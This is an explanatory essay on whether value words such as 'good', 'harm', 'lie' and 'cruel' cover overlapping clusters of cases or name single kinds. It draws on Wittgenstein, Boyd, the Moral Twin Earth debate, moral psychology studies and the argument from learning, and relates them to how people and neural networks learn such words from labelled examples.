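# Learning value words that cover several loosely related clusters

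## What is a family resemblance concept?

A family resemblance concept is one whose cases are linked by overlapping similarities, although no feature belongs to all of them and only them. The standard example is "game". The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) gave the idea its best-known statement in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953. On one common view, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a concept is a body of information that a thinker uses to sort things and draw inferences about them.

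Wittgenstein suggested that "good" works much like "game". "Good" is a value word, a word people use to evaluate, as are "harmful", "fair" and "honest". Children and some computer programs learn such words largely from examples, where someone presents a case and indicates whether the word applies. If the cases it applies to have no feature in common, it is not obvious what the learner learns from them.

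### Games, threads and the word "good"

Wittgenstein imagines a critic who complains that he has described many uses of language without saying what makes them all language. He replies that no one thing does, and uses games to explain. To anyone who insists that all games must have something in common, he says "don't think, but look!" Board games share many features with card games, but some features drop out and others appear. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, though of very different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of the other features.

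Wittgenstein compares the similarities among games to those among members of a family, who share build, eye colour, gait and temperament in different combinations. He also compares them to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, not because one fibre runs the whole length. Someone could object that all games do share something, namely the long list of their features joined by "or". Wittgenstein calls this playing with words, like saying that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

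No one has drawn a boundary around "game". People can draw one for a special purpose, but the word was usable without it, just as "one pace" was a usable measure before anyone fixed it at 75 cm. To explain the word, we describe some games and add that these "and similar things" are games. Wittgenstein denies that giving examples is a second-best method, used because the teacher cannot put some common element into words. The pupil is meant to go on from the examples to other cases in a certain way. The explanations a person could give fully express what that person knows about games, including the examples, the analogies and the cases the person would hesitate to include.

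In §77, Wittgenstein discusses "good" by comparing definitions to sharp copies of blurred pictures. Someone copying a blurred red rectangle can draw a sharp one, although several different rectangles would do equally well. If the colours merge without any hint of an outline, a circle or a heart would do just as well as a rectangle. Wittgenstein thinks that anyone looking for definitions of our concepts in ethics or aesthetics is in this second position. He recommends asking how we learned the word, from which examples and in which "language-games", his term for the activities in which words have their use. This makes it easier to see that "the word must have a family of meanings".

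This is a weak argument, since how a child learns a word does not settle what adults mean by it. Kuusela, in *Wittgenstein and the unity of good*, therefore reads the passage as advice on method, namely that someone who keeps failing to define a word should check whether it has several uses before searching harder. In one of Kuusela's examples, an adult tells a child to let another child play with her toys, and "good" applies to what someone does (and later, to why they do it). In another, a fairy tale ends with all well in the kingdom after the witch's defeat, and "good" applies to how things have turned out, with no action by the child. Wittgenstein made a stronger claim in lectures of 1932–33. He said that, given how we learn "good", it would be "astonishing" if one general meaning covered all its applications. He also described a continuous transition from one group of good things to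 the next, possibly reaching things that bear no similarity to those at the start.

### Definitions, natural kinds and property clusters

The older view is that a word like "good" has a definition, meaning a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example is "bachelor". A bachelor must be unmarried and a man, and nothing more is needed. Part of the view's appeal, as the entry on concepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that people can use the same few conditions to learn a concept, sort new cases, and determine what the word refers to. But philosophers have found very few uncontested definitions, and since Edmund Gettier attacked "justified true belief" as a definition of knowledge in 1963, they have not agreed on a replacement.

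Gold, by contrast, is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world however we classify things and that supports reliable inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the chemical elements as the paradigm. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that something that looks just like gold but lacks atomic number 79 is not gold. People could still use the word long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. The boundaries between elements also exist in nature, since chlorine has seventeen protons, argon has eighteen, and no atom lies in between. So a learner who has only seen yellow, shiny samples may have a poor idea of gold, but later corrections can converge on a fact about what gold is. Sometimes a word that people thought named a single kind turns out to cover more than one, as "jade" covers two distinct minerals.

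Biological species fit this model badly, because individuals vary and species change. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a species is a homeostatic property cluster: its typical properties occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, though no single property is strictly required. Human height is an example. Very few people are taller than 2.5 metres. Those who are usually have serious disorders and often die early, so they have fewer children, and the next generation contains few people of that height as well. Inheritance, development and the demands of an environment all act in this way. The boundaries of such a kind are vague, but inference within it is fairly safe, since whatever produced the usual combination in past cases is still at work in the next. (The philosopher Carl Craver has objected that people partly decide by convention where one mechanism ends and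 another begins. Boyd also used property clusters in ethics, as an account of what "good" names.)

A family resemblance needs no such mechanism, only similarities among the members. This makes it riskier to infer from one member to another. Knowing that something is a game, for example, tells you little about whether it has a winner. You also cannot tell which structure a word has from a list of features alone, because the same pattern of partly shared features could come from a mechanism in the world or merely from the way speakers have extended the word from case to case.

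### Four cases and four features

Suppose that a word applies to four cases, and that four features (A, B, C and D) are relevant to it.

| Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Any two cases share exactly two features, but no feature is present in all four cases, because each is missing from one. A definition that requires A leaves out case 4, and one that requires both A and B leaves out cases 3 and 4. The "or" list is too broad, because it would include something that had only A. A rule that applies the word to anything with at least three of the four features does work. It covers all four cases, excludes anything with two features or fewer, and extends to a case with all four, which is not in the table.

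Psychologists adopted this type of rule from Wittgenstein. In prototype theory, which grew out of experiments by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis in the 1970s, a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties.

In this small example the word does have a definition, because "at least three of four" is itself a necessary and sufficient condition. But there is no single feature that one could point to in every case. Wittgenstein accepts that we can set the limits of a concept with a rule like this, but holds that we do not use "game" that way, and new games keep appearing with features that nobody had listed. Any two cases in the table also share at least two features, while cases in his thread can be linked without sharing any. In a chain of cases with features ABCD, BCDE, CDEF, DEFG and EFGH, neighbours share three features, but the two ends share none.

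### A looser structure: "harm"

Some words may cover separate clusters of cases with little overlap. The cases in a cluster are more similar to one another than to other cases under the same word. "Harm" plausibly has at least three clusters: bodily injury, humiliation, and loss through unfair treatment. The features below are simplified, and most people would say that no harm occurred in the last two cases.

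| Case | Strong force | Exposed body | Belittling remark | Audience | Loss of money | Broken rule | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch to the jaw | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Jeer in front of a class | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bonus withheld against the contract | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Demolition before a crowd | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
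| Friends teasing each other at a pool | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Counting features no longer works, because all five cases have two features and no threshold separates the harms from the rest. Giving some features more weight does not help either. Suppose a learner awards points for each feature and answers "harm" whenever the total reaches a pass mark. The punch and the jeer must both reach it, so their combined points must be at least twice the pass mark. The demolition and the teasing must both fall short, so their combined points must be less than twice the pass mark. But both pairs contain the same four features (force, exposed body, remark, audience), so the two sums are equal and no choice of points can meet both conditions. A learner can still judge all five cases correctly by treating the word as a union of clusters, which means checking for each harmful combination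 separately.

"Harm" may not have this structure. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, sets out the main single-definition account, on which an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had it not happened. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* rejects that account and argues that neither comparing a person's condition with some other condition nor ignoring such comparisons can capture every harm. It proposes instead that some harms consist in losing well-being and others in the presence of ill-being. People who have to apply the word tend to work from a list. For example, the AI company Anthropic, in *Building safeguards for Claude*, sorts the possible harms from its Claude models into physical, psychological, economic and societal harms and harms to individual autonomy. Such a list does not refute the single definition, since each category might be one way of being worse off.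 But it suggests that the definition would not save a learner much work, because the learner would still have to recognise injuries, humiliations and unfair losses by quite different signs.

The clusters under "harm" are related, so the word is not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) gives the river bank and the financial bank as an example of two unrelated meanings that share a word form. In a manuscript of the early 1930s, Wittgenstein wrote that "game", unlike "bank", does not just have several independent meanings, because there are many transitions between the things we call games. The cases in the four-feature table overlap directly. The clusters under "harm" overlap less, but intermediate cases connect them, such as a slap in front of colleagues, which both injures and humiliates. A rough test supports this, since "The punch and the insult both harmed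 him" is an ordinary sentence, while "The otter and my savings are both in the bank" is a pun.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that a word with one general meaning can cover distinct groups of cases. Aunts may be mothers' sisters or fathers' sisters, but "aunt" just means a sister of a parent. Distinct groups therefore do not prove that a word lacks a common definition, and someone has to look for one and fail before drawing that conclusion.

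### What the learner has to go on

A learner is a person or program that receives examples and must then judge new cases. A feature is any way cases can differ that the learner can detect. A label is a teacher's verdict on an example. A teacher who marks a message "harmful" gives a yes-or-no label, which records only whether the word applies. Writing "harmful: humiliation" adds a cluster label. With yes-or-no labels, the learner sees the last column of the table above and gets no hint that the three harms belong to different groups.

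Teachers also leave exclusions unstated. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, someone says "Shew the children a game", and the listener teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker did not mean that sort of game, but need not have thought of dice when making the request.

Many of the programs that now learn value words are neural networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called its internal activity, and training adjusts the network until its answers fit the labels. Each list marks a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar cases tend to lie near one another. A direction is a line in this space along which some feature grows stronger or weaker. To find out what information the activity contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activity whether, for instance, a case involves humiliation. A successful probe shows that the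 information is present, but the network may not use it to produce its answers.

Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score another model's outputs, then train that other model to earn high scores. If the reward model has learned the wrong meaning of "helpful" or "harmful", the other model can learn the wrong behaviour.

Training on yes-or-no labels can end in three ways. The learner may acquire every cluster, so that it recognises new injuries, humiliations and unfair losses. It may acquire only some of them. If 80 of 100 harmful examples are injuries, 15 are humiliations and 5 are unfair losses, a learner that recognises only injuries still catches 80 of the 100, and you can't tell from the overall figure that it misses the other two clusters completely. Or it may acquire a blend, a single standard made from the features of all the clusters. Suppose a learner gives one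 point for each of the six features in the harm table, and a crowd watches a wrecking crew knock down a hotel whose owner sold it at a loss. The event harmed nobody in any of the three ways, but it gets three points, for force, an audience and a loss of money, while the punch to the jaw gets only two.

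## Are value words family resemblances or names of single kinds?

Whether a learner should look for one thing behind a value word depends on whether there is one thing to find, which could be a single property in the world that the word names or a single kind of judgement that people make when they apply it. A word can have one without the other. Gardeners who call a plant a weed all judge roughly that it is growing where they don't want it, but weeds share no botanical property that other plants lack. By contrast, people recognised acids by their sour taste, their effect on dyes and their action on metals, and chemists later traced all these signs to one feature of the molecules.

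### Boyd's case that "good" names one thing

Richard Boyd, who proposed that biological species are homeostatic property clusters, thinks moral goodness is one too. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) defends moral realism, the view that moral statements are true or false largely independently of our opinions about them. Boyd starts from human goods, meaning whatever meets people's important needs. Besides bodily and medical needs, he tentatively lists psychological and social ones, including love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic and intellectual expression, and physical recreation.

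Boyd claims that these goods tend to occur together. In moderation they support one another, as when friends take up a sport together and help each other through an illness. He suggests that social arrangements also hold them together, including mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, rules of courtesy, and ready access to education and information. On this account, moral goodness consists of the cluster of goods and the mechanisms that unify it. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or sustains the mechanisms.

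Good things therefore need not resemble one another. Visiting a lonely neighbour and founding a public library look very different, but each promotes part of the same cluster. Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, performance, handling, comfort and durability can conflict, but they go together at moderate levels, and better engineering lets them go together at higher ones.

Boyd's account claims more than family resemblance. In the older cluster theories, which he associates with "ordinary language" philosophy, speakers' concept of a thing determines which properties count and how much each one weighs. For Boyd, the facts determine both. His example is health, where medical research can settle a doubtful case and sometimes shows that what most people would have said is wrong. Someone who disputes whether solitaire is a game has nothing comparable to investigate. The mechanisms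 also support predictions, so if Boyd is right, a policy that gives people more control over their lives will probably improve their friendships or their health as well.

On Boyd's account, when a thing has some of the properties in a cluster and lacks others, there may be no further fact that decides whether the word applies. He does not think a sharper definition would help. If medical researchers needed a precise line between "healthier" and "less healthy" for a statistical study, and medical theory did not supply one, they would try to draw it so that it favoured no particular result. But we usually sort things into natural kinds to guide our expectations about new cases, and a line drawn to be neutral cannot do that.

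A teacher could not write the definition down, either. Adams (2003) explains in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* that Boyd considers the causal roles of ethical properties too complex for a reductive definition, partly because those roles include relations to other ethical properties.

### Do human goods really hang together?

Boyd's view depends on a claim about people and societies, that goods usually rise and fall together, and he admits that this claim is optimistic. He aims only to show that moral realism is plausible. As evidence, he notes that rival moral theories agree about almost all actual cases. Suppose one theory gives friendship twice as much weight as control over one's life, and another does the reverse. They will agree about any policy that increases both, and can disagree only when a policy increases one at the expense of the other. If goods do usually rise and fall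 together, such conflicts will be rare outside philosophers' invented examples.

But the theories may agree for another reason. Philosophers tend to reject a theory that gives the wrong answer about familiar cases, so the remaining theories will agree about those cases whether or not the goods support one another.

Goods can also cluster in some people's lives at other people's expense. Boyd says people could explore their need for art only once some cultures gave at least some classes the leisure to produce and enjoy it. In such a society, friendship, education and art might go together for the leisured class because everyone else works long hours. Boyd can reply that a society without equality or democracy lacks some of the mechanisms, so his theory predicts a weaker cluster there. His account of the mechanisms would be doubtful if the goods were no more closely linked across whole populations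 in democratic and egalitarian societies than elsewhere. It would gain support if improving one good regularly improved the others and removing a mechanism weakened those links.

Even if Boyd is right about "good", his account may not apply to other value words. He says that a complete theory would have to examine obligation and justice, which he treats as derived from the good and does not analyse in detail. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, reject Boyd's approach and defend a single condition for "wrong". On their view, an action is wrong just when it shows that the agent lacks empathy, and we can know this without empirical research.

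### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd also has to explain how "good" comes to name this cluster when most speakers have never heard of it. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no natural description could define "good". One can sensibly ask whether a thing that fits any such description is good, but nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives the common reply that two terms can differ in meaning but pick out the same property, as chemists discovered "water" and "H₂O" do.

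On Boyd's theory of reference, a word names a kind if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. This allows for large errors, since Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Boyd thinks that facts about human well-being have likewise influenced the use of "good" enough for the word to refer to the cluster. To the objection that sixteenth-century talk of the divine right of kings served the well-being of kings, he replies that talk of rights could help kings only because people already connected it with real needs of their own.

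Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in the early 1990s. They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Most people who consider the case conclude that "water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes the moral version. In it, people on Earth apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness overall, and this property regulates their use of the word. People on Moral Twin Earth apply "good" to actions that they could will as a universal law. Both communities use the word to decide what to do and resent people who ignore it.

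Boyd's theory seems to imply that the two communities are talking about different properties. But suppose an Earthling says it is good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. Horgan and Timmons think we clearly hear a disagreement about one thing. If so, "good" does not get its reference the way "water" does. The two communities share the use of the word to guide action and feeling, and a learner who had picked up only the pattern in one community's examples would have missed this.

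Väyrynen replies that the argument overlooks a condition in Boyd's theory, that speakers refer to goodness only if they can learn more about it over time. If both communities keep reasoning and their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and Boyd's theory fits the intuition. If their views never converge, even without bias or bad luck, then at least one community is failing to learn about goodness. The explanation must be that "good" plays a different role there, that the community started with much less accurate beliefs, or that its methods are less reliable. Väyrynen argues that on any of these explanations, it is no longer clear that both communities mean the same thing.

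The reply saves Boyd's theory, but it implies that whether two communities now mean the same thing depends partly on where their reasoning would lead, and perhaps nobody can tell that in advance. Väyrynen also leaves open whether reference requires this ability to learn.

Other critics distrust the intuition. Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, points out that Putnam changed only the chemistry of water, while Horgan and Timmons change a set of properties that people care about deeply. He also objects that they describe Boyd as saying that a single natural property regulates each moral term, when Boyd proposed clusters. In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson reports that Michael Rubin examined several such complications in 2008 and concluded that none seriously affects our judgement about the case.

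Geirsson adds that people can genuinely disagree even if their words refer to different things. Two cooks with different standards for "spicy" can still argue about how much chilli to put in the soup. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence that people's words refer to the same property. But Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, gives versions of the objection that involve no disagreement between people, only one person who keeps a moral belief while recognising that it does not, or might not, match the facts that supposedly fix what the belief is about.

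Geirsson's own objection to Boyd is more relevant to learning. If fool's gold had been in all the places where we find gold, its colour and shine would have regulated people's use of "gold", so Boyd's theory seems to imply that fool's gold would have been gold. Boyd could answer that research determines which properties define a kind. Geirsson replies that this is a claim about definition, while Boyd's theory of reference depends on whatever guides the use of the word. The Earthlings' verdicts might likewise follow signs of goodness, such as smiles and thanks, that are easier to see than goodness itself.

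### One kind, or several uses of one word?

Boyd's opponents need not conclude that "good" is a mere family resemblance. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, proposes that moral terms name moral kinds. A moral kind groups things in a way that matters for deciding what to do or approve of, rather than for causal explanation, as a natural kind does. On this view, the consequences favoured on Earth and the principles favoured on Twin Earth could fall under one moral kind, even though a scientist would see no reason to group them. We would need the best moral theory to know whether they do. A similar idea motivates the shapelessness thesis, which holds that the cases an evaluative word covers share nothing that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms.

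Another worry is that "good" has several uses. Bloomfield (2003), in *The Rules of "Goodness"*, distinguishes three. People call a person or a life good ("Mother Teresa was a good person"), they call an act good *for* someone because of its effects, and they say it was good *of* someone to do something because of the motive it reveals. Bloomfield thinks these uses do not reduce to one, and that this partly explains why the dispute between moral theories has lasted so long. He recommends "healthiness" as a better model for "good" than "water", since what is healthy depends on facts about the creature. Likewise, something may be good for one person and bad for another, and neither fact is a matter of opinion.

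Several uses of a word can also belong together in the way the uses of "healthy" do. Aristotle noticed that we call a diet healthy because it produces health, and a complexion healthy because it is a sign of health. The diet and the complexion need not resemble each other, but the word applies to both because each is related to the health of a body. Bloomfield's last two uses fit this pattern rather well. An act may be good for someone because it contributes to a good life, and good of someone because it is a sign of good will. A learner could classify many examples correctly without knowing which of these relations each one illustrates.

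### Is moral judgement one kind of judgement?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley (2014) argue in *Are Moral Judgments Unified?* that moral judgements share no distinctive feature that would let researchers generalise from some of them to all. They consider six candidates: content, the way the judgements feel, their force, their form, their function, and the brain mechanisms behind them. On content, for example, many moral judgements concern harm, but people also condemn acts that they describe as harmless, and a dentist who judges that a treatment will hurt is not making a moral judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley conclude that scientists should study narrower groups of moral judgements.

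In *Moral Judgment as a Natural Kind*, Victor Kumar (2015) looks for unity in how people think of moral wrongs. He argues that they typically treat a moral wrong as serious, wrong in other places too, wrong whatever an authority says, and objectively wrong. His evidence comes from psychologists' studies of how children judge different kinds of rule. Young children tend to say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission.

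The four features do not always occur together. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Far more participants accepted the whipping when the story was set 300 years ago, when such punishment was common, than when it was set today. This would refute a definition that required every moral wrong to be wrong at all times. It is a weaker objection to Kumar's view, which treats moral judgement as a homeostatic property cluster and so allows for exceptions.

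Kumar and his opponents are therefore partly applying different standards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley could be right that no feature is shared by all moral judgements and only by them, and Kumar could still be right that moral judgements form a kind in Boyd's looser sense. Whether they do depends on whether the four features go together across many sorts of wrong and many cultures, and whether some psychological mechanism explains why. If people regularly treated unfairness as independent of authority but disloyalty as a matter of local rules, that would favour dividing moral judgement into separate kinds.

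Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, divides morality into five foundations in its best-known form: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has its own typical triggers and emotions, and cultures build on them to different degrees. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek, 2009) found that American liberals gave most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five. Researchers have since looked for the same foundations inside language models.

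Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that perceived harm underlies all of these judgements. By harm they mean an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. Someone who condemns flag-burning may see damage to the nation, and someone who condemns a sexual act may see damage to the soul. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward (2014), in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, tested acts that researchers had designed to have no victim. Participants who had to answer quickly were more likely to see a victim in them. If people invented victims only to justify a verdict they had already reached, time pressure should have made them less likely to see one.

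Fast responses are evidence for a link between wrongness and perceived harm, but they could also come from a learned association between the two. A better test would change how much harm people perceive while keeping the act otherwise the same. Schein and Gray should expect this to change judgements about loyalty and sanctity as well as cruelty. If only judgements about cruelty changed, that would support separate foundations.

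Even if Schein and Gray are right that all moral judgement traces back to harm, a learner might not have one simple thing to look for. "Damage" in their sense covers broken bones, lost reputations, weakened nations and corrupted souls. If the injuries, humiliations and unfair losses that people call harm already form separate clusters, a theory based on harm would still contain those clusters.

### Evidence from "lie" and "good character"

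In *Prototype Semantics* (1981), Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that a typical lie has three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these features, and asked 67 people whether the speaker in each had lied and how sure they were. They converted the answers to a scale from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie).

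| Statement false | Speaker believes it false | Speaker means to deceive | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 6.96 |
| no | yes | yes | 5.16 |
| yes | yes | no | 4.70 |
| no | yes | no | 4.61 |
| yes | no | yes | 3.66 |
| no | no | yes | 3.48 |
| yes | no | no | 2.97 |
| no | no | no | 1.06 |

In the story rated 5.16, a girl says she is sick to avoid a test and then turns out to have measles. A story about a guest who praises a dismal party out of politeness was rated 4.70. Coleman and Kay concluded that "lie" has no list of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that its features contribute different amounts. Averaged over the stories, the speaker's belief that the statement is false adds about 2.6 points to the rating, the intention to deceive adds about 1.5, and the statement's being false adds about 1.0.

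The same numbers also fit a simpler account, that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. The four stories that meet this condition score above 4, the midpoint of the scale, and the other four score below it, so the condition alone predicts the average verdict on every story. The differences within each group might only reflect how confident people feel. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983), in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of "odd number" than others, although the term has an exact definition. Graded ratings therefore cannot show that a word lacks an exact definition.

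Later experiments tested whether a true statement can be a lie. Angelo and John Turri (2015), in *The Truth About Lying*, also let participants answer that the speaker had tried to lie but failed. Most people chose this answer when the statement happened to be true, which suggests that a lie must be false after all. Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016), in *Lying Despite Telling the Truth*, argued that the wording of the options had produced this result. When they asked different questions, most participants said that a speaker who accidentally told the truth had lied. Whether a lie must be false is still disputed, but both sides still require that the speaker believe the statement is false.

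The results for "good character" are different. Daniel Lapsley and Benjamin Lasky (2001), in *Prototypic Moral Character*, had people list the traits of a person of good character, and had others rate how central each trait was. In a memory test, participants read some of the traits and later tried to recognise them. They were more likely to falsely recognise a trait they had not seen if it was central. So people seem to have a mental summary of a good person and use it to fill in missing details. Good people could still share a defining feature, since most of us have a similar summary of gold, which has a defining feature. To show that "good character" covers separate clusters, researchers would have to find that groups of traits, such as those related to courage and those related to kindness, vary independently, and that people count someone as good for having either group.

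The evidence favours one central condition for "lie", with disputed additions, and a learner that ignored what the speaker believed would get many cases wrong. "Good" has at least three uses, which may all depend on one idea of a good life, but whether the goods in such a life form the cluster Boyd describes is still an open empirical question. People seem to recognise harm by more varied signs than they use to recognise lies, even if one definition covers every case of harm. "Fair" and "just" need to be studied separately, because we can't infer how their cases are related from Boyd's cluster of goods or from the ratings of lies.

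## Can a value word be learned if its cases share no pattern?

A child who has heard adults call hitting, lying and name-calling unkind can usually tell that hiding a classmate's shoes is unkind too. Some philosophers think a child can extend a word from a limited number of cases to new ones only if the cases have something in common that the child can pick up. Supporters of the shapelessness thesis think the cases may have nothing in common that can be described in non-evaluative terms.

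### McDowell's outsider

The thesis goes back to John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). McDowell was arguing against philosophers who split a value judgement into two parts, the perception of a neutral fact and a feeling of approval or disapproval about it. If they were right, an outsider who did not share a community's feelings could still learn to spot the neutral facts, and so could apply the community's value words correctly. Suppose the outsider lists acts that the community calls cruel, with a neutral description of each. McDowell argues that, however long the list grows, there may be no neutral way to group just those acts together, so the outsider might have no idea which other acts belong on it.

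In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes examples from philosophers who followed McDowell. Margaret Little notes that kicking a dog, making fun of a thin-skinned person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not cruel. An outsider who concluded from the dog example that cruelty means causing pain would wrongly include the spinal tap. Simon Kirchin describes someone who refuses to share chocolate with a young child who desperately wants it. Refusing might be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, and sharing might be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin suggests that such variations can continue indefinitely, so no neutral description can capture everything that "kind" covers.

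McDowell allows that an act is cruel because of its ordinary features. He accepts that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, so two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. But the features that make one act cruel need not resemble those that make another cruel. Similarly, a botanist who knew nothing about gardening would struggle to see what the plants on a list of weeds had in common.

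McDowell thinks that members of a community can apply a word to new cases because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. This includes common interests and feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous and what is similar to what. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice what they have in common, and still have no idea why they count as pious. But the foreigner might learn to predict fairly well when people will apply the word, even without understanding why it applies.

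Väyrynen distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. On the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" does not contain a neutral description of cruel acts, so people can understand the word without knowing one. On the strong version, no neutral description unites the cruel acts at all, not even one that people would have to discover. The weak version can be true of a word when the strong one is false. For example, all water is H₂O, but people can understand the word "water" without knowing that. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. McDowell claims only that supervenience does not rule it out. Kirchin concludes that it may be true for all we know, to which Väyrynen replies that it may also be false.

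### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that the way we learn moral words does rule it out. Their opponents are moral particularists, who think that the features of each situation determine what is right and that moral principles do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out the argument in four steps. In simplified form, they are:

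1. Two worlds that are exactly alike in every natural respect are also exactly alike morally.
2. There is therefore a true generalisation from natural facts to moral ones. Someone with unlimited time could list every natural way for an act to be right, with "or" between the items, and any act that fitted the list would be right.
3. The items on the list have something in common. Otherwise people, who meet only a limited number of cases, could never have learned to apply "right" to new ones.
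4. A generalisation whose items have something in common is a moral principle.

It follows that there are moral principles. Most of the dispute concerns step 3, because particularists can accept the list in step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that all sides generally agree that such a list would not be a principle. The list would be enormously long, contain many irrelevant details and explain nothing.

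Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that moral words may be family resemblance concepts, whose cases share no single feature but only a "disjunctive commonality", meaning a list of features joined by "or". Wittgenstein dismissed such lists as playing with words, but Tsu points out that they are not all equally trivial. Suppose there are only four games. Games 1 and 2 share feature F1, games 2 and 3 share F2, and games 3 and 4 share F3. Each is "game 1, game 2, game 3 or game 4", but this list only names the cases and doesn't help with a fifth. Each also has "F1, F2 or F3". Someone who has learned this second list can apply it to a fifth game, and may find that it gives the wrong answer.

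### What the critics deny

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, denies step 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he appeals to prototype theory. Typical birds fly and have feathers, but penguins cannot fly and some chicks have no feathers. We still recognise them as birds because they have enough of the typical properties. Dancy thinks we can learn "right" in the same way, from the properties of typical right actions, even if no property belongs to all of them.

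This reply works against someone who expects every right act to share one feature, but not well against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because "has enough of the typical properties" is itself a pattern. For example, the rule that a case needs at least three of the features A, B, C and D is equivalent to the list "ABC, or ABD, or ACD, or BCD". They could accept such a rule as the kind of pattern they had in mind.

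Dancy also suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Lawton (2015) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Argument in Moral Philosophy*. Two networks can be equally good at telling right from wrong even if their connections differ in strength, so no particular arrangement of connections stands for "right". Lawton reports two objections by Salay. The first is that different arrangements can represent the same thing, just as Roman numerals and binary code can represent the same telephone number. The second is that a network could never settle down during training if right acts had no pattern. The second objection goes too far, because Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained large networks on images with random labels, and the networks memorized the labels.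 But such a network can do no better than chance on new images, so success with new cases is better evidence of a pattern than successful training is.

Tsu also rejects the support for step 3, arguing that people could be competent with a word whose cases share nothing. He borrows a dilemma from Jay Garfield. If the common pattern were enormously complex, people could not learn it, and if it were simple, someone should have been able to state it by now, but nobody has, even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people follow patterns they cannot state, as when they notice that a sentence is ungrammatical. Tsu thinks the three would then have to explain how we learn such patterns. Neural networks now provide at least one kind of explanation, since a network can be trained to sort new cases correctly even though nobody, including its designers, can write down the rule it follows.

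Jackson, Pettit and Smith also find it incredible that we could apply a word so consistently to cases that had no pattern in natural terms. Tsu replies with the example of jade. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, but people consistently call both of them jade. Tsu dismisses the shared property of being jadeite or nephrite as trivial, just as "stealing or killing" would be a trivial account of wrongness. The list indeed doesn't explain why the two minerals belong together, but it is more useful to a learner than Tsu allows. Because it lists kinds rather than individual stones, a learner can use it to classify a stone that nobody has seen before. It therefore belongs with the useful one of the two lists of games that Tsu distinguishes.

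Tsu's other point about jade, which matters more for learning, is that whether jadeite and nephrite are similar depends on how one measures similarity. The principle that similar things deserve the same word is empty until someone says which similarities count. Two learners who saw the same examples but noticed different similarities could therefore extend a word to different new cases.

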